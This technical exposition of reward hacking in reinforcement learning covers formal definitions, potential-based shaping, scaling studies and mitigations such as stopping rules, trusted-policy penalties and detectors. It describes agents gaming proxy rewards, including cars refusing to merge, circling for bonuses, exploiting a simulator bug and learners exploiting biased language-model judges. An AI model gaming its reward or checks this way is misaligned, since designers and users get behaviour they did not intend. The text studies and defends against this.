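Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁ for expected return under one reward function and J₂ for expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same return when one has a higher true return.

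Suppose every crash on the ten-segment road causes one minor injury. The true penalty is then about 113,000 at the transport department's prices, but the designer has written 1,000.

| Policy | Steps without a crash | Crashes per 100,000 trips | Proxy return (C = 1,000) | True return (C = 113,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | 10 | 996 | −19.9 | −1,135 |
| Fast on the first five, slow on the last five | 15 | 549 | −20.4 | −635 |
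| Slow throughout | 20 | 100 | −21.0 | −133 |

The proxy reward ranks the three policies in the reverse of their true order. The planner gains about 1 in proxy return by driving fast throughout, but loses about 1,000 in true return.

Raising C to 1,200 corrects the order, although that is only about a hundredth of the true penalty. C = 1,200 ranks all 1,024 deterministic policies exactly as C = 113,000 does, but the rankings can differ when policies choose at random. For example, policy A drives slowly on the last five segments, while policy B drives slowly on the first five and, with probability 0.05, on the sixth. B takes about 0.1 steps longer than A and prevents about 4.5 crashes per 100,000 trips, or roughly 2,200 steps per crash prevented. A therefore has the higher return when C = 1,200, but B does when C = 113,000.

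Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all small variations on some policy, two rewards that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. This is because return is a weighted sum of state-action frequencies, the same quantities that the linear program for a constrained MDP uses, so each reward amounts to a direction in the space of frequencies. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and a randomised policy can make that change. Restricting the set to only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because those sets also include small variations.

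When the set of policies is finite, there are gaps between them, so an unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that varies across policies and doesn't exactly reproduce the true reward's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. The result helps an exact planner, which can limit itself to the finitely many deterministic policies, but it doesn't specify which proxy the designer should write.

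Leaving details out of a reward can be risky. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. They suggest that omissions are safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. This rule can fail when the included details differ in value. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.9, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The proxy then ranks cleaning the bedroom, worth 1.5, above cleaning the attic and kitchen, which it scores as 1 but which are truly worth 1.9.

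The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts disagreements about policies that no planner would choose. With C = 1,200 the planner drives slowly throughout, which is also the best policy under the true reward, yet the two rewards are still hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition closer to what a designer worries about. They say that hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. If the base policy is slow driving, C = 1,000 leads to hacking and C = 1,200 doesn't.

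### Rewards for progress

Shaping rewards are a common source of such errors. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

The road vehicle would do much the same if it could reverse. Suppose it gets a bonus of 10 for each segment it completes and loses nothing for going back. Driving slowly forwards and back over one segment takes four steps, which subtract 4 from the reward, so each loop earns 6, minus a little for the risk of a crash. The vehicle therefore earns more by repeating the loop than by driving to its destination.

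In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as 10 for every completed segment. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the vehicle now gains 10 by completing a segment and loses 10 by going back, so the loop earns no bonus. More generally, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards are

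[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term except the last, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount is the same for every policy, so shaping shifts all returns from a given starting state equally and doesn't change which policy is best.

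*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this result and its conditions. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of shaping on transitions preserves the optimal policies in every environment. In a run that never ends, the final term vanishes as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. When runs can end, the standard solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential added by the previous step, so any potential added by the last step would otherwise remain.

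Setting the potential to zero at the end can produce odd-looking rewards. With a potential of 10 for each completed segment, the vehicle has collected 90 by the start of the last segment and loses all of it on arrival. A designer might take this for a mistake and give arrival a potential of 100. That would add an arrival reward of 100 and lower the crash penalty needed for slow driving by about the same amount. With C = 1,100, the vehicle would then drive slowly throughout instead of fast.

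Counting up from −100 to 0 removes the penalty on arrival, but a crash on the first segment now receives a shaping reward of 100. This is harmless because a vehicle that arrives safely receives the same 100 in ten parts. A designer who removes the apparent bonus for crashing in effect raises C for early crashes.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, in order to speed up learning. It considers tasks where only the goal gives a reward. If the potentials are zero at the end of an episode, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, even if one came much closer. The method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end.

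The potential-based form is also a better way to discourage near misses. Earlier, a penalty of 50 on a small gap raised the effective penalty for some crashes from 1,120 to 2,120. If the designer instead gives the small-gap state a potential of −50, the vehicle loses 50 on entering it and gets 50 back on leaving, whether it leaves by slowing down or by crashing. The effective penalty stays at 1,120, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead gets an early warning.

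In value iteration, this kind of shaping is equivalent to using Φ instead of zero as the first guess at the values. Bahrpeyma describes a similar equivalence for some learning algorithms. How good the guess is affects the number of sweeps needed but not the final policy, so no choice of Φ can correct a crash penalty that was too low.

### Whether better optimisation makes matters worse

A weak optimiser may overlook a policy that exploits a mistake in the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger learners exploit such mistakes more. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of increasing size and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks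 earned less true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

The clearest case is a motorway junction where a learner controls some of the cars joining from a side road. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 25 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

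This change was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks. Checking typical behaviour would also have missed most of the faulty proxies, because all but one of those that Pan and colleagues examined were positively correlated with the true reward. They found similar effects from longer training, finer control and better observations.

One of the five cases, the insulin task, is debatable. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the "true" reward was the expected cost to a patient who couldn't easily afford treatment. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure, though many doctors would probably prefer the proxy.

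*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a vehicle makes two independent choices: how often to overtake slow lorries and how often to drive fast through puddles. Both save time, so the proxy reward gives each a weight of 1. The designer's true reward gives overtaking a weight of 2 and driving fast through puddles a weight of −1, because it soaks pedestrians.

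| Stage of optimisation | Overtakes | Splashes | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Overtaking reaches its limit | 100% | 70% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy return rises fastest if overtaking and splashing both become more frequent. At first this raises the true return too, because the extra overtaking adds more than the extra splashing subtracts. Once the vehicle overtakes every lorry, only splashing can increase further, and the true return falls.

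In any finite MDP, the possible state-action frequencies form a shape with flat sides and corners. Optimisation moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then continues along that side. After each change of direction, further optimisation may lower the true reward, and this is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is large.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation should stop once the gain in proxy return, per unit of distance moved in the space of frequencies, drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. For larger problems, they first remove the part of the vector that no policy can affect. In the table, the proxy's vector has length √2, or about 1.41, and setting θ to the actual angle of about 72° gives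 a cut-off of 1.34. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 1. Optimisation therefore stops at the middle row, which has the highest true return.

One study tested how often a planner overoptimises a proxy reward on grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. It used value iteration and varied how closely the policy followed the computed values, from choosing at random to always taking the action with the highest value. As the policy followed the values more closely, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. A planner can therefore overoptimise a proxy without making a learner's errors, though it didn't in most of these experiments.

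Optimising the proxy reward can lower the true return from the start. On the road with C = 1,000, every increase in fast driving raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Both rewards give −1 per step and a penalty for crashing, but they favour opposite options in the only choice the vehicle has.

More recent studies often concern language models, whose rewards may come from another model's judgments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in such a judge to make the start of hacking visible. Learners discovered a bias earlier when it was more entangled with the genuine reward. This finding has limited relevance to rewards that a designer writes by hand for a planner, because an exact planner accounts for every term from the start and produces the exploiting policy without an intermediate stage where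 someone might notice a trend. However, the designer can inspect the finished policy before any vehicle uses it.

### A wrong reward or a wrong model

If the vehicle drives fast where its designer wanted it to slow down, the error may be in the model rather than the reward. Suppose C = 1,200 is correct, but the model gives fast driving a crash probability of 0.0009 per segment instead of the actual 0.001. Slow driving then appears to prevent fewer crashes than it does, so the planner slows down only if C exceeds 1,250. With C = 1,200 it drives fast throughout, just as it does with a correct model and C = 1,000.

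Engineers can tell an error in the reward from an error in the model by comparing the return the planner predicted with the return the vehicle gets, using the written reward for both. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that policies which exploit a faulty model may perform substantially worse in reality than the model predicted. If only the reward is wrong, the actual return matches the prediction, but people still dislike the result.

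This test needs a lot of data when harm is rare. The faulty road model predicts 896 crashes per 100,000 trips, but the vehicle has 996. Engineers would need about 40,000 trips, including about 400 crashes, for the difference to reach two standard errors. They would do better to test the crash probabilities before planning with them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats errors in the reward and errors in the transition model in a common framework. It calls two transition models exploitable if, under the same reward, policy π has a higher value than π′ in one model and a lower value in the other. For any such pair of models, it constructs a wrong reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies under the correct model. An observer who sees only that the planner chose the worse policy therefore can't tell which error caused the choice.

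Model errors can't always reproduce reward errors, because transition probabilities don't affect returns when an action's reward is the same in every state and the policies ignore the state. Exploitation of model errors is also harder to rule out. Restricting the planner to finitely many policies guarantees that some useful unhackable proxy exists, but not a useful unexploitable model. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation, with a chosen tolerance, can't occur.

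Planning can fail even with a correct reward if the model is bad enough. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) uses a shooting game in which a hit earns 10 and a bullseye 20. A flawed model predicts screens that never occur in the game, and the planner needs rewards for those screens too. Even "perfect" reward functions could lead to catastrophic plans, while rewards fitted to the model's own predictions could produce good ones. Rewards fitted this way work only for that model, so engineers would have to refit them after improving it.

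Pan and colleagues found a simulator bug by accident when they rewarded agents in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by triggering the bug, which held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on. A policy planned in that simulator would have been worthless for a real aircraft, and changing the weight on shooting wouldn't have helped.

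*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) limits the planner so that it relies less on errors in its model. One known way is to plan with a lower discount factor, because prediction errors build up over long plans. But a lower discount factor can introduce an error in the reward, because it also shrinks distant penalties. This is why the vehicle skipped a brake check and crashed 500 steps later.

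### What each remedy assumes

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires the designer to put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the overtaking example, the rule never stops the optimisation if the designer sets the limit below 45°, so it gives no protection. A generous limit is safe but reduces the true reward obtained. The rule prevented the rise and fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the environment.

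Stopping early has another drawback for vehicles. These experiments began optimising from a policy that chooses actions at random, so stopping partway leaves a policy that still takes some actions scoring badly under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers as another way to limit optimisation. These choose at random among the better-scoring options of a trusted policy instead of taking the best one, and they need a trusted policy that rarely does anything disastrous.

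Laidlaw and colleagues also use a trusted policy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated, with correlation r, in the situations where that policy takes the vehicle. Outside those situations the proxy may be arbitrarily wrong, so they subtract a penalty for going there. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's state-action frequencies depart from the trusted policy's. Suppose r = 0.9 and the new policy spends half its time in situations where the trusted policy spends 1%. Then χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed 2.1 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. The bound gives no guarantee if the trusted policy never visits those situations.

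Matching frequencies is different from matching actions. A vehicle with a 1% chance of departing from the trusted action on each step will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step trips, and a single departure may lead somewhere unfamiliar. Laidlaw and colleagues compared both approaches on three of the tasks Pan and colleagues used. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

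| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, keeping actions similar | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, keeping frequencies similar | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Keeping frequencies similar prevented hacking in all three tasks and improved on the trusted policy. In the pandemic task, though, it achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, because a policy that must stay close to a mediocre one can't become much better. The table also somewhat overstates performance, since it uses the best of several penalty weights for each method. The theory supplies a weight, but it depends on r, which a designer can't estimate without some measurements of the true reward.

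Other researchers have built on this approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the assumption of a correlated proxy and applies robust optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy. It proves, under its own assumptions, that the true return of the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as high as that of the trusted policy.

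A person can review a plan without calculating a correlation or an angle, but must be able to recognise a bad plan. This is easy when a car parks on a side road for ever, or when a boat-racing agent goes round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the boat's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a policy before deployment, whatever reward produced it.

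Automatic screening could reduce the number of policies that people have to review. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector that did best on the COVID task scored 88% there but only 71% on the junction where cars refused to merge. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

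Watching trips is a poor way to find rare harms. A reviewer who watches 20 fast crossings of the road has an 82% chance of seeing no crash, and the fast policy looks better than the slow one because it arrives sooner. If the planner instead reports its predicted crash rates, 996 per 100,000 trips for fast driving and 100 for slow, most people would see that the penalty is too low. But these rates come from the planner's own model. If the model underestimates the danger of driving fast, the reviewer will approve the policy because of the same error that led the planner to choose it.
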